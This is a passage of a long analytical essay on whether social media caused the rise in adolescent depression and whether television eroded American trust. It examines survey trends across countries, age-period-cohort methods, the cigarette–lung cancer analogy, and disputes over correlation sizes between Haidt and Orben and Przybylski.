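Screening and coding do not directly affect an anonymous school survey, but greater openness could. If girls in 2021 were less ashamed to admit feeling hopeless than girls in 2011, the survey would record a rise in hopelessness even if its true rate had not changed.

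In the CDC's figures, the share of girls who reported persistent sadness rose from 36% to 57% between 2011 and 2021, while the share who reported attempting suicide rose from about 10% to 13%. If mood follows a bell curve and every girl's mood had worsened by the same amount, a shift large enough to produce that rise in sadness would have raised attempts to about 23%. This model is crude, because attempts depend on much more than mood. Still, the gap between 23% and 13% is large enough to suggest that many of the additional girls who reported sadness were either less severely distressed or more willing to report it.

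In 2023 the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the "prevalence inflation" hypothesis, which holds that campaigns to raise awareness of mental health have two effects. Some people recognise symptoms they would previously have missed, which makes the figures more accurate, while others begin to interpret ordinary unhappiness as a disorder. A boy who is nervous before a party might decide that he has an anxiety disorder, stay at home, and become more anxious. In their account, the higher figures then lead to more campaigns.

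On this account, some of the added illness is real but was caused by the awareness campaigns. Foulkes and Andrews presented this as a hypothesis to test, and one trial lends it some support. In a study of about 1,000 Australian pupils aged 13 and 14, those who had lessons in managing emotions reported slightly more depression and anxiety afterwards than those who had ordinary classes. But the lessons taught coping skills, unlike an awareness campaign, and the results of one course can't show why depression rose across a country.

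Prevalence inflation could affect diagnoses and most survey answers. KFF's *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* reports that diagnosed anxiety has increased among adolescents, and changing labels would affect this kind of figure most. SAMHSA's questions about depressive episodes are somewhat less vulnerable because they cover particular symptoms and how long they lasted. But someone who has learned to watch for those symptoms may remember more of them.

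None of these explanations works well for suicide. Coroners sometimes record suicides as accidents, and they may have become more willing to call a death a suicide. But better recording could explain the whole increase at ages 10 to 14 only if officials missed about two thirds of suicides in that age group in 2007. Suicide rates are also an imperfect measure of mental health, because they depend on other things, such as access to guns. And the increase began before most teenagers had smartphones.

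So at least part of the American decline in mental health was real, especially among girls. The rise in reported sadness probably overstates it.

### Where young people became unhappier

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world, also asks whether they feel lonely, left out or awkward at school. In 2021 Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reported that school loneliness rose between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of 37 countries, all but South Korea, and that the number of students with high loneliness scores nearly doubled. The questions stayed the same and the countries have different health systems, so changes in American screening and diagnostic coding can't explain the rise. But the questions cover only school, so they might miss friendships that students have elsewhere.

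Across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the share of students in PISA surveys who rated their life satisfaction between 0 and 4 out of 10 rose from 16% in 2018 to 18% in 2022. PISA first asked the question in 2015, when most teenagers in these countries already had smartphones, so it has no figures from before smartphones were common.

The evidence from a longer series is more mixed. Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026), in *World Happiness Report 2026*, compare how people rated their lives in 2006–2010 and in 2023–2025. Among 136 countries ranked by the change among under-25s, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand placed between 122nd and 133rd. In those four countries and in Western Europe, youth wellbeing fell both in absolute terms and relative to older adults. In the other eight of the report's ten regions, which contain about 90% of the world's population, it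 rose on at least one of those measures.

The loneliness and happiness findings can both be right. PISA covers more rich countries than poor ones, and a student can feel more left out at school while thinking that life overall is going well. Where incomes are rising fast, young people may rate their lives more highly for reasons unrelated to friendship. Life ratings are also a poor substitute for a measure of depression. Helliwell and colleagues found that worry became more common among the young across much of the world, but the larger increase in sadness was confined to the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

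Regional differences in youth wellbeing are hard to reconcile with the claim that social media makes young people unhappy wherever it spreads. Latin American countries combine heavy use with high youth wellbeing. In the Middle East and North Africa, between 20% and 40% of users spend more than five hours a day on social media, and youth wellbeing has not fallen. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that patterns of use are similar around the world and that differences in use do not explain the large drops in English-speaking countries and Western Europe. They still think heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries.

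Haidt and Rausch limit their historical claim to "many Western nations", so it does not include falling wellbeing elsewhere. They still need to explain why the same apps would do so much more damage in Canada than in Mexico. Close families or strong religious communities, for example, might plausibly protect young people, and researchers could test this by checking whether wellbeing fell less among religious teenagers within Canada. Without such a test, a theory that allows for protective cultures can fit almost any pattern of decline across countries.

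Social media could still be harming individuals in places where average wellbeing has not fallen. Heavy users in the Middle East and North Africa report more stress and depressive symptoms than other people there, and better schools or jobs might be offsetting the harm in the regional average.

Any single cause, whether smartphones or something else, would have to be present in both the English-speaking countries and Western Europe, and either absent or outweighed almost everywhere else.

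### Improvement since 2021

The latest American figures are better. In SAMHSA's survey, which used comparable methods throughout this period, the share of 12–17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from 20.8% in 2021 to 19.5% in 2022, 18.1% in 2023, 15.4% in 2024 and 15.1% in 2025. The number of adolescents affected fell from 5.2 million to 3.7 million.

HCPLive (2026) described a fall of nearly 40% by 2024. The analysis it drew on, which used the same survey, put the rate at 20.5% in 2021 and 14.8% in 2024, a fall of about 28%. The larger figure seems to come from dividing the change by the 2024 rate instead of the 2021 rate.

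Girls remain much worse off than boys. In 2021, 29% of girls and 12% of boys had a major depressive episode, according to the federal summary *Adolescent Depression*. The averages for 2022 to 2024 were 26.0% for girls and 9.8% for boys, according to SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025).

The share of adolescents who had seriously considered suicide also fell, from 12.9% to 10.4% between 2021 and 2025, and the share who had attempted it fell from 3.6% to 2.9%. These figures are uncertain because, in 2025, 7.2% of adolescents said they were unsure whether they had seriously considered suicide and another 6.6% did not want to answer. Together, these two groups outnumbered those who said yes.

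The CDC's school survey also shows improvement. Langreo (2024) reports in *Teen Mental Health Showing Signs of Improvement* that persistent sadness fell from 42% of students in 2021 to 40% in 2023, when the figure was 53% for girls and 28% for boys. CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) found that sadness had fallen significantly further by 2025 and that suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts had also fallen, though sadness was still more common than in 2015.

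Wise (2026) notes in *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing* that critics think the CDC left key data out of this report. But the CDC's report isn't the only evidence of improvement. New Hampshire DHHS's *NH DHHS Releases 2025 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Results* reports that sadness among high school students there fell from 44.2% in 2021 to 34% in 2025. Levels vary by state, and the gap between girls and boys persists. In Maine, 38% of girls and 19% of boys reported such sadness in 2025, according to the Maine Integrated Youth Health Survey's *Mental Health Among Maine High School Students* (2026).

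One widely publicised figure suggests the opposite. Mental Health America's *Youth Reporting Frequent Thoughts of Suicide Reached Record High in 2025* (2026) reports that 51% of the 97,000 under-18s who took its online depression test had frequent suicidal thoughts. But young people usually take such a test because they are worried about themselves. The percentage would rise if mildly unhappy teenagers stopped taking the test, even if nobody became more suicidal.

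A change in how openly teenagers report distress could explain falling survey figures as easily as rising ones, so deaths are again a useful check. Provisional figures for 2022 showed suicide rates about 18% lower than in 2021 at ages 10 to 14 and 9% lower at ages 15 to 24. A single year is weak evidence, particularly for the youngest group, in which suicide is rare, but the drop suggests that the improvement was more than a change in how teenagers answer questions.

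### Did either side see it coming?

Depression among teenagers fell by about a quarter between 2021 and 2024, but their internet use stayed high. In Pew Research Center surveys, 46% said they were online "almost constantly" in 2022, 2023 and 2024, up from 24% in 2014–15.

The pandemic is the obvious explanation for the fall. If school closures and isolation temporarily raised depression in 2021, it would have fallen afterwards regardless of social media's effects. This fits Haidt's side fairly well, because phones could keep depression high while the pandemic added a temporary spike. His theory predicts that the rate will settle well above its pre-2012 level, and so far it may be doing so. The rate hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, and 15.1% is close to the 15.7% that SAMHSA recorded in 2019, although the change of method makes this comparison unreliable. If the rate kept falling towards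 8% while teenagers spent just as long on social media, the pandemic would be a weak defence of the theory.

Haidt's supporters might also credit parents and schools that have restricted phones. Most statewide school phone bans took effect after depression had started to fall, so they can explain at most the later part of the improvement. Better sleep is not an obvious explanation either, because the CDC found that fewer students got at least eight hours on school nights in 2025 than in 2015, and its highlights do not list sleep among the improvements after 2023.

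The trend among young adults is harder to reconcile with the idea that heavy smartphone use during puberty does lasting damage. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* reports that the share of 18–25-year-olds with any mental illness fell from 33% in 2021 to 29% in 2025, and the share with serious mental illness fell from 17% to 12%. On average, the 2025 group had got smartphones at a younger age than the 2021 group. Recovery from the pandemic could be masking damage from puberty, but that damage was evidently too small to stop the age group's mental health from improving.

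The sceptics' explanations don't fit the trend neatly either. Odgers emphasises caregivers' mental health and parents' deaths from overdoses. But American overdose deaths stayed above 100,000 a year from 2021 to 2023, while adolescent depression was already falling. Caregivers' mental health fits better, since SAMHSA found that the share of adults who had a depressive episode fell from 8.5% to 7.4% between 2021 and 2025. Yet some of that fall came from 18–25-year-olds, few of whom have teenage children, and the share of adults with any mental illness did not change significantly.

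Prevalence inflation should produce further increases for as long as awareness campaigns continue. Someone who thinks it caused most of the earlier rise would need to show that the campaigns had faded or lost their effect by 2022.

New Hampshire's health commissioner, Lori Weaver, credits accessible services for the improvement. More treatment may well have helped, but it doesn't fully explain the change. CBS News reports that the share of adolescents getting mental health treatment rose almost every year from 2009, including the years when depression was rising.

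The years since 2021 haven't tested Haidt and Rausch's prediction about what would happen if adolescents used social media much less, because use stayed high. Haidt and Rausch also didn't say that mental health could improve only in that way. Odgers's account doesn't specify how far depression should fall as families recover. Both accounts are therefore compatible with the improvement, though neither forecast it. A continued fall at current levels of use would be much stronger evidence against Haidt's account than the fall so far.

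## What timing and birth cohorts can show about causes

Putnam and Haidt argue from history in much the same way. They find when a national trend changes course, check whether a technology was spreading at about that time, ask which birth cohorts changed, and try to rule out other changes as the cause. Failing any of these steps casts doubt on a theory. But a theory can pass them all and still be wrong, because survey data can't fully separate the effects of age, date and year of birth, and because each country has only one history to check.

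### Three effects and two pieces of information

Suppose a survey finds that older people trust others more than younger people do. They may have become more trusting as they aged (an age effect), or they may have been more trusting since childhood (a cohort effect). If the national average also falls between surveys, something may have lowered everyone's trust at once (a period effect), or trusting older people may have died and been replaced by less trusting young people.

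Researchers usually separate causes by varying one and holding the others constant. They can't do this with age, survey year and birth year, because birth year is the survey year minus age. Everyone who was 40 in 1990, for example, was born around 1950, so researchers can't compare 40-year-olds from different birth cohorts in that year.

The algebra shows how serious this is. Suppose each effect is a straight line:

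trust = constant + α × age + π × survey year + γ × birth year

Adding any number *k* to α and γ and subtracting it from π changes the prediction by *k* × (age − survey year + birth year). This change is always zero, because birth year is survey year minus age. The new slopes therefore give the same predictions as the old ones, and even a survey of the whole population could not show which set is correct.

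These invented figures give the percentage of people who trust others:

| Survey year | Aged 20 | Aged 40 | Aged 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 40 (born 1950) | 50 (born 1930) | 60 (born 1910) |
| 1990 | 30 (born 1970) | 40 (born 1950) | 50 (born 1930) |
| 2010 | 20 (born 1990) | 30 (born 1970) | 40 (born 1950) |

On a reading like Putnam's, nobody's trust changes over their lifetime. The share of people born in 1950 who are trusting stays at 40%, and each generation is 10 points less trusting than the one born 20 years earlier. The age effect α and the period effect π are therefore zero, and the cohort effect γ is −0.5 points per birth year.

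With a *k* of 0.5, the generations don't differ. Ageing raises trust by 10 points every 20 years and changing times lower it by 10, so people born in 1950 stay at 40%. With a *k* of 1, both effects double to 20 points, and each generation is 10 points more trusting than the last. All three accounts reproduce every number in the table.

Following the same people for years doesn't separate the effects of aging from the effects of changes in the country, because both happen over the same years. For *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025), Silver, Keeter and colleagues asked more than 4,000 Americans about trust in March 2020 and again in February 2025. In that time 14% gained trust and 11% lost it. The small net gain could come from being five years older or from changes in the country.

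### What can break the tie

Researchers have to bring in information from outside the survey. Many assume that one of the three effects (age, period or cohort) is zero. In *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, the sociologists Fosse and Winship (2019) consider this a stronger assumption than researchers usually need, and they list Putnam among those who have made it. They add that it is partly testable, because only the straight-line part of each effect is ambiguous.

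Adding *k* does not change where a trend bends or by how much. Suppose trust is level across generations born up to 1940 and then falls by 0.5 points with each later birth year. Adding a *k* of 0.5 makes it rise by 0.5 points a year up to 1940 and stay level afterwards. In both cases, the slope drops by 0.5 at 1940. A researcher can therefore conclude that something changed with people born around 1940 without knowing whether trust began to fall or stopped rising. The same is true of a bend in a particular calendar year.

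A researcher can also assume a range for one effect instead of an exact value. In the invented table, trust never changes within a generation, so ageing and the times must cancel out. If other evidence showed that ageing raises trust by 0 to 4 points over 20 years, the times would have lowered it by the same amount. Each generation would then be 6 to 10 points less trusting than the one before, which rules out the account in which later generations are more trusting. Fosse and Winship similarly assumed that the effect of age on American homicide rates rises during adolescence and falls after young adulthood, which left only a narrow range for the period and cohort effects.

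The most direct remedy is to measure the suspected cause. If generations differ only because of the television they watched as children, a researcher could replace birth year with childhood viewing hours. This would fail if viewing had risen by exactly the same amount with every birth year, because the two measures would then be perfectly correlated. The results would also be misleading if generations differed in other relevant ways. Putnam couldn't make this substitution because his main figures measured how much adults watched at the time of the survey.

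### Putnam's generations

Putnam acknowledged this problem in 1995, writing that cohort analysis "inevitably involves more unknowns than equations" and that researchers also had to rely on plausibility, historical knowledge and simplicity. Because the generations he studied had not become more civic between 1972 and 1994, he concluded that ageing had little effect until very late in life. The alternative is that ageing made people more civic while changes affecting all generations made them less so. Putnam's account is simpler, because the alternative needs two opposing effects of about the same size. But he already accepted that such changes had reduced engagement in the 1980s, so the alternative only requires that their effect was larger than he thought.

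His second check compared answers to the same question about trust from two national surveys. The first set of answers came mainly from 1964 to 1976, and the second from 1972 to 1994, when members of each generation were on average ten years older. If ageing made people more trusting, trust should have been higher in the second set, but it was 5–10% lower. This check has the same weakness as the first, because a large enough fall in trust across all ages during those years would hide a rise with age.

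Some evidence suggests that trust rises with age. Robinson and Jackson (2001), in *Is Trust in Others Declining in America?*, analysed surveys from 1972 to 1998 and found that trust was lowest among the youngest adults, rose until middle age and then levelled off. If they are right, Putnam's comparison somewhat exaggerates the differences between generations. They still found that each generation born after the 1940s was less trusting than the one before, and that from the 1980s trust fell among young and middle-aged adults.

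Other analyses divide the decline in trust between periods and cohorts differently. Schwadel and Stout (2012), in *Age, period and cohort effects on social capital*, found that trust fell considerably across both. Downey, in *Trust and Well-Being*, found a drop of about 30 percentage points across 60 years of births and almost no period effect. An analysis of national surveys from 1972 to 2012 reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding little sign of a cohort decline after controlling for education, race and religion.

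Different assumptions probably explain much of this disagreement. Downey splits the change into cohort and period effects only, so any effect of ageing has to appear as one of those. By contrast, Fosse and Winship show that the popular hierarchical age-period-cohort model tends to force the cohort slope to about zero. When they applied it to American data on trust, trust fluctuated across generations with no overall trend. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that the generational decline Putnam described didn't happen, but the model would tend to produce that result even if it had.

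The studies agree more closely on which birth cohorts the decline in trust began with. Robinson and Jackson, Schwadel and Stout, and Downey all find high trust among people born up to the 1940s and a decline among those born later. Putnam put the turning point at around 1930. The later date fits his case against television, at least for trust, because people born in the early 1930s were nearly grown up when television arrived, while those born in 1950 were still children.

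Television explains the trend after the bend less well. Childhood exposure jumped between people born in the 1930s and those born in the 1950s. After that, nearly every child had a television at home and viewing grew slowly, yet trust kept falling. In the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 77% of Americans born before 1960 said most people can be trusted, compared with 55% of those born in the 1970s, 43% of those born in the 1990s and 35% of those born in the 2000s. Television may have started a decline that continued for other reasons. Downey notes, for example, that children born in the 1980s had less trusting parents than earlier generations did. If so, the size of the later decline doesn't show how much harm television did.

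The pollsters similarly argue that social media can't have started a decline that was under way decades earlier. They also found that 59% of people who used at most one platform trusted others, compared with 46% of those who used five or more. But heavy users are younger, and within each birth cohort the difference had no consistent direction. Among people born in the 2000s, 34% of both the lightest and the heaviest users trusted others. This is decent evidence that an individual's own use makes little difference to their trust, but the comparison would miss an effect on a whole generation.

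The evidence on membership is worse for Putnam's account. Schwadel and Stout found that membership in formal groups was comparatively stable, though relatively high among people born in the early 1920s and early 1930s. This pattern fits Schudson's idea of an exceptional generation better than it fits a steady decline from parents to children.

Differences by race provide another test of whether television reduced trust. Wilkes (2011), in *Re-thinking the decline in trust*, found that trust fell across both cohorts and periods among white Americans but not among black Americans. Black families bought televisions too, so if television generally made people distrustful, their trust should also have fallen, although it had little room to fall. Putnam found that only about 17% of black Americans trusted most people between 1972 and 1994, after adjusting for education. Silver and colleagues put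 the figure at 21% in 2023–24, with little difference between young and old.

In 1995 Putnam forecast that Americans in 2010 would join, trust and vote even less unless something gave civic life a large boost. Trust did fall, from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. But the fall doesn't confirm that generations were the reason, because, as Fosse and Winship explain, straight-line forecasts are the same whichever slopes a researcher chooses. In the invented table, all three accounts predict that 10% of 20-year-olds will be trusting in 2030.

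Trust was still 34% in 2023–24, although members of older, more trusting generations had continued to die, so something must have offset their loss. In the Marquette polls, trust among people born in the 2000s rose from 23% in 2021 to 35% in 2026. Perhaps the country was recovering from the pandemic, or perhaps more of this group had reached their mid-twenties and become more trusting with age. Increases in trust, like declines, can be hard to attribute to either age or events.

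Trust has also risen by about 10 points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, according to World Values Survey figures that Silver and colleagues cite. People in all five countries watch television and carry smartphones, so neither technology alone is enough to make a country less trusting.

### How firm is 2012?

Haidt's thesis combines a claim about a period with one about a cohort. Phones might have made teenagers unhappy from about 2012 for as long as they kept using them, or they might have done lasting damage to people who had them during puberty. Surveys of 12–17-year-olds can't distinguish these effects, because the respondents are always about the same age and a new cohort enters each year. The two claims make different predictions about the same people at 25 or 30. Someone who was already 25 in 2012 should have escaped any damage that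 occurs only during puberty.

In *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*, Haidt dates the start of the epidemic to around 2012, at the same time in the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. When Twenge blamed smartphones in a 2017 magazine article, critics thought she was relying on only two or three years of data. Haidt argues in *Academic Pressure Cannot Explain the Mental Illness Epidemic* that later figures proved her "absolutely right". Those figures did show that the rise lasted, but they add much less to the case about its cause, because there is still only one upturn to explain, even with ten years of data after it.

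The starting date also depends on the measure. Among American girls, suicides were rising from 2007 and emergency visits for self-harm from 2009, before most teenagers had smartphones. A graph that starts in 2010 leaves out these earlier increases, so 2012 looks more like the beginning.

It is also unclear which date the bend should match. A researcher could choose the launch of the iPhone in 2007, the launch of Instagram in 2010, or about 2013, when half of American teenagers probably had a smartphone. If the harm could take up to three years to appear, a bend in any year from 2007 to 2016 would fit at least one of these dates. The match would be informative only if the researcher chose the technology and the delay before looking at the mental health figures.

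The shape of the rise in teenage depression could provide a stricter test. Smartphone ownership among American teenagers roughly tripled between 2011 and 2015. If ownership itself caused the harm, depression should have risen fastest in those years and slowed as the remaining teenagers got phones. Instead it was still rising in 2019. Perhaps teenagers spent more hours on their phones, or got them at younger ages, or the damage built up over time. These explanations are all plausible, but anyone who proposes one should show that its timing matches the rise in depression.

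Even an accurate date can't identify a cause if several things changed at once. If ten possible causes all changed within a year or two of 2012, the American figures would fit all ten about equally well. A survey of a million American teenagers would measure the change in trend more precisely than a survey of ten thousand, but it would not provide a second change against which to test the causes.

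A simultaneous rise in five countries is strong evidence against a purely American cause, but weaker evidence that phones are the cause, because the five countries adopted them at about the same time and share a language. New ways of talking about mental illness could have spread among them just as quickly.

Haidt and Rausch also cite the PISA surveys, in which the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly between 2015 and 2018 in 40 of 47 countries and territories. It rose significantly only in South Korea. A fall this broad is hard to blame on national politics or school systems, but the series starts too late to show when the fall began. Comparing places that got the same technology in different years is a much better test.

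### The financial crisis and other rivals

Haidt and his colleagues argue partly by elimination. Twenge rejects 13 alternatives in *Here are 13 Other Explanations For The Adolescent Mental Health Crisis*, leaving smartphones and social media as the remaining explanation. According to *Changes in Parents’ Mental Health Did Not Drive the Adolescent Mental Health*, a post on Haidt's site, every rival explanation conflicts with the timing of the epidemic, its demographics or its international spread. Haidt's introduction to *Is Economic Deprivation the Real Cause of The Adolescent Mental Health Crisis?* mentions one proposed cause, the fear created by school shootings and lockdown drills. That fear might have affected American children, but it can't explain the crisis in Britain.

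The 2008 financial crisis is a more serious candidate because it affected many countries. Haidt replies that teenage mental illness kept rising through the 2010s while the American economy improved, and that loneliness at school increased around the world only after 2012. He adds that Canadian girls suffered just as much although Canada's crisis was mild, and he asks why a recession would hit younger teenage girls hardest.

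The first reply is a convincing argument against the idea that unemployment directly depressed teenagers. American unemployment peaked at 10% in late 2009 and then fell for a decade, so its effects should have faded. The comparison with Canada is even more convincing because it tests the theory where the supposed cause was weaker. The question about girls is less effective because boys got smartphones too, so Haidt must also explain why smartphones would harm girls more.

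Someone could defend the crisis theory by adding a delay. Perhaps losing a home or watching parents lose their jobs at the age of seven makes a child more likely to become depressed at thirteen. Depression would then rise in the years after 2012, even as the economy recovered, and fall once most teenagers were too young to remember the crisis. It did fall after 2021. The Canadian evidence still counts against this version, and the fact that the dates can fit is not enough reason to believe it. But Putnam allowed television a delay of decades, and Haidt thinks harm during puberty may last, so their supporters can't object to delays in principle, though they can ask for evidence that children whose families suffered most in the crisis later became more depressed.

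The same tests should apply to phones, which also spread through regions where young people's wellbeing held up much better. If Haidt's supporters answer that local cultures protected young people there, defenders of the financial crisis theory could also appeal to protective conditions.

*The Anxious Generation wants to save teens*, a critical article about Haidt's book, describes his challenge to name a better cause as an appeal to ignorance. That is a little harsh, because eliminating rival causes is a normal way to reason, and each one that fails makes the remaining ones more likely. But the method works only if the list includes the true cause. It also tends to reject causes that contributed to only part of the rise. If five changes each produced a fifth of it, none would match the whole pattern, and an investigator looking for a single cause could wrongly dismiss them all.

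### Why the case against cigarettes succeeded

Researchers have traced a slow national trend to a product before, in the case of lung cancer and cigarettes. Lung cancer was rare in 1900 and a leading cause of cancer death by mid-century. Cigarettes spread over the same decades, but so did cars, factories and better X-rays, so the national trend alone could not show that cigarettes were the cause.

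The difference in when men and women took up smoking helped a great deal in showing that cigarettes cause lung cancer. In the United States, men took up cigarettes in large numbers around the First World War and women mostly a generation later. Lung cancer followed in the same order. The male death rate from the disease peaked in about 1990 and then fell, as more men gave up or never started, while the female rate peaked roughly a decade later. Polluted air and better diagnosis would have affected both sexes at about the same time. Researchers could also compare cohorts, because some generations smoked far more than others. Fosse and Winship include each cohort's smoking behaviour among the direct measures that can replace birth year.

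Smoking also had a very large effect on individuals. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reported on smoking, studies had found that the average male smoker was about nine or ten times as likely to develop lung cancer as a non-smoker, and heavy smokers at least twenty times as likely. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that some people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a vulnerability to cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking did nothing and a hidden trait explained a ninefold risk, the trait had to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody could find such a trait.

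The same calculation is much less reassuring for social media, where Haidt and Rausch's risk ratio for depression was 2.65. To explain all of it, a hidden trait would have to be at least 2.65 times as common among the heaviest users as in the comparison group. Family conflict, bullying or earlier unhappiness might plausibly differ that much, alone or together. The size of the ratio therefore can't rule them out, though this doesn't show that they explain it.

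Researchers also had evidence about the delay from studies of individual smokers, which showed that risk grew over decades of smoking and was lower among people who had quit. So they didn't have to choose whatever delay made the national curves match. No study has yet followed smartphone users from a first phone at eleven into middle age.

Men and women got television together, and boys and girls got smartphones at about the same time, yet depression rose more among girls. Haidt's explanation for the difference may be right, but it depends on a separate claim about how girls and boys differ. The cigarette theory required no such claim, because researchers could predict the gap in lung cancer between men and women from when each group took up smoking. The nearest equivalent to women who started smoking late would be a large group of otherwise similar teenagers who got smartphones ten years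 after everyone else.

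## How strongly social media use tracks poor mental health

The case against cigarettes relied partly on a very large gap in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers. Researchers have looked for a similar gap in mental health between heavy and light users of social media, but they disagree about its size even when they analyse the same teenagers' answers.

In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys, two American and one British, covering 355,358 adolescents. They found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues later reanalysed the same surveys and found a much stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls. Twenge and Haidt's team reproduced Orben and Przybylski's results when it made the same analytical choices, so the difference came from those choices and not from a miscalculation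 by either team.

### Twenty thousand analyses of one survey

Researchers analysing such a survey must decide which kinds of technology to count, which questions measure wellbeing and what to control for. They can end up with the combination that suits their theory, sometimes without noticing. Orben and Przybylski therefore used specification curve analysis, which runs many defensible combinations and reports the whole range of results. Orben describes the work in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis.

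The British data came from the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows children born around 2000. The teenagers answered 24 questions about their wellbeing, and their caregivers answered 25. Researchers could measure wellbeing with any set of the teenagers' questions or any set of the caregivers'. With six measures of technology use and the option of adding controls, this allowed about 604 million analyses, of which Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004. The median link was −0.032, meaning that teenagers whose technology use was one SD higher had wellbeing 0.032 SD lower. The medians in the American surveys were −0.035 and −0.005.

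These links are tiny but probably not due to chance. Orben and Przybylski created 500 artificial versions of each dataset in which technology use and wellbeing were unrelated, and none produced a median as large as the real one. But some choices changed the British result a great deal:

| Analyses included | Median link with wellbeing |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Electronic games only | +0.013 |
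| Teenagers' own answers | −0.046 |
| Caregivers' answers | About 0 |
| No controls | −0.068 |
| With controls | −0.005 |

Twenge and Haidt's team changed the original analysis in four ways. They looked at social media separately from television and games, and at girls separately from boys. They also dropped controls for factors that might be part of the harm, and kept the questionnaires with the most questions from dominating the results. Haidt (2023), in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic*, puts the resulting link for girls at roughly *r* = 0.20, compared with less than 0.05 under the original choices.

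An invented example shows how averaging can shrink a link this much. Suppose the correlation between social media use and depression is 0.20 for girls and 0.08 for boys, or about 0.14 overall. If half the analyses instead measure television or games, which in this example have no link with depression, the average falls to 0.07. If half the analyses in each group also replace depression with an unrelated outcome, it falls to 0.035. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks* argues that such averaging helps explain why researchers with the same data keep disagreeing.

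Haidt's claim is mainly about girls, social media and depression, so it makes sense to test that combination. But an analyst who tries enough combinations of sex, platform and outcome will find a fairly large link somewhere by chance. Orben reports that a 2017 analysis of social media by Twenge and colleagues gave a more negative result than about 88% of the alternatives in the same survey. The median of 20,004 analyses isn't necessarily the right answer either, because it gives a poor analysis as much weight as a good one. Przybylski accuses Haidt of vote counting, which has a similar weakness.

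### Controls and caregivers

Controls made a large difference in the British data. Orben and Przybylski controlled for family income and the mother's distress, but also for how close teenagers felt to their parents and how much they disliked school. Suppose a girl argues with her parents about her phone, and the arguments make her depressed. Closeness to parents is then a mediator, part of how the phone harms her, and controlling for it hides some of the harm. But if she went online to escape parents who were already difficult, closeness is a confounder, and leaving it out overstates the harm.

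Both things probably happen, and a survey that questions each family once can't separate them. Some of the drop from −0.068 to −0.005 may also come from a change in who was analyzed. Orben and Przybylski left out anyone with a missing answer, so the typical analysis with controls covered about 6,600 people instead of 11,000.

The link also disappeared when caregivers rated the teenagers' wellbeing. Orben suggests that asking one person about both technology and mood may create part of the correlation. A girl who feels bad about herself might give gloomier answers to every question, including the one about her screen time. But caregivers can miss depression, and their questionnaire also covered lying, fighting and restlessness, which are less relevant to Haidt's thesis.

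### A small correlation and a doubled risk

Haidt and Rausch prefer Kelly and colleagues' analysis of the same British cohort. Among 10,904 children aged 14, depression was about twice as common in those using social media for at least five hours a day as in those using it for less than one. This difference is compatible with a small correlation.

Take 1,000 teenagers, of whom 250 are heavy users. Suppose 50 of the heavy users (20%) and 75 of the other 750 (10%) are depressed. The risk ratio is 2. The correlation between being a heavy user and being depressed is the difference in risk, adjusted for how common heavy use and depression are:

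*r* = (0.20 − 0.10) × √(0.25 × 0.75) ÷ √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.13

Heavy use therefore explains about 1.7% of the variance in depression. It is a poor guide to who is depressed, because 200 of the 250 heavy users are not. Yet if heavy use caused the whole difference in depression rates, it would account for 25 of the 125 cases. For a rarer illness, with rates of 2% and 1%, the risk would still double, but *r* would fall to 0.04.

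Haidt and Rausch report the same correlation, 0.13, for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, citing Jeff Hancock and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis, or pooled analysis, of 226 studies. After Babel gives lower figures from the same meta-analysis, 0.12 for depression and 0.13 for anxiety. Critics of Haidt more often cite the meta-analysis's headline result, a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall wellbeing.

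The overall figure is so low partly because it includes outcomes such as social connection. In *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation*, Hancock tells Scientific American that using social media is "essentially a trade-off" between very small benefits and very small costs. Adding up the benefits and costs is reasonable for judging whether the average user is better or worse off, but it is a bad way to look for a link with depression, since one girl's closer friendships don't make another girl less depressed.

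Correlations can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. Haidt notes that moderate users are often no worse off than non-users, and that depression rises faster at higher levels of use. The digital rights group EFF cites a study of 100,000 adolescents in which moderate users had better wellbeing than both non-users and the heaviest users. A correlation across all these users would partly cancel the rise in wellbeing from no use to moderate use against the fall at heavier use.

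The curve also casts doubt on one of Haidt and Rausch's estimates. They cite a meta-analysis in which each extra daily hour on social media was associated with 13% higher odds of depression. Since American teenagers now average about five hours a day, Haidt and Rausch extrapolate that even average use is associated with a risk of depression more than 50% higher than little or no use. This assumes that the first hour adds as much as the fifth, which the British data don't support.

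### How small is too small?

Orben and Przybylski concluded in 2019 that the effects of technology use on wellbeing were "too small to warrant policy change". For context, they compared technology use with other things the surveys measured. In one American survey, eating potatoes was linked to lower wellbeing nearly as strongly as technology use was, and in the British survey, wearing glasses was linked to it more strongly. Haidt replied that marijuana use and binge drinking were fairer comparisons, and that among girls, social media use was more strongly linked to poor mental health than either.

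Ranking activities by their correlation with wellbeing reveals very little about which ones are harmful. In Orben and Przybylski's British results, technology use had about the same link with wellbeing (−0.042) as binge drinking (−0.043) and being arrested (−0.041). Wearing glasses had a stronger negative link (−0.061), but nobody would conclude that glasses are worse for teenagers than getting arrested. In the other American survey, listening to music had a stronger negative link (−0.182) than smoking cigarettes (−0.103), perhaps because unhappy teenagers listen to more music.

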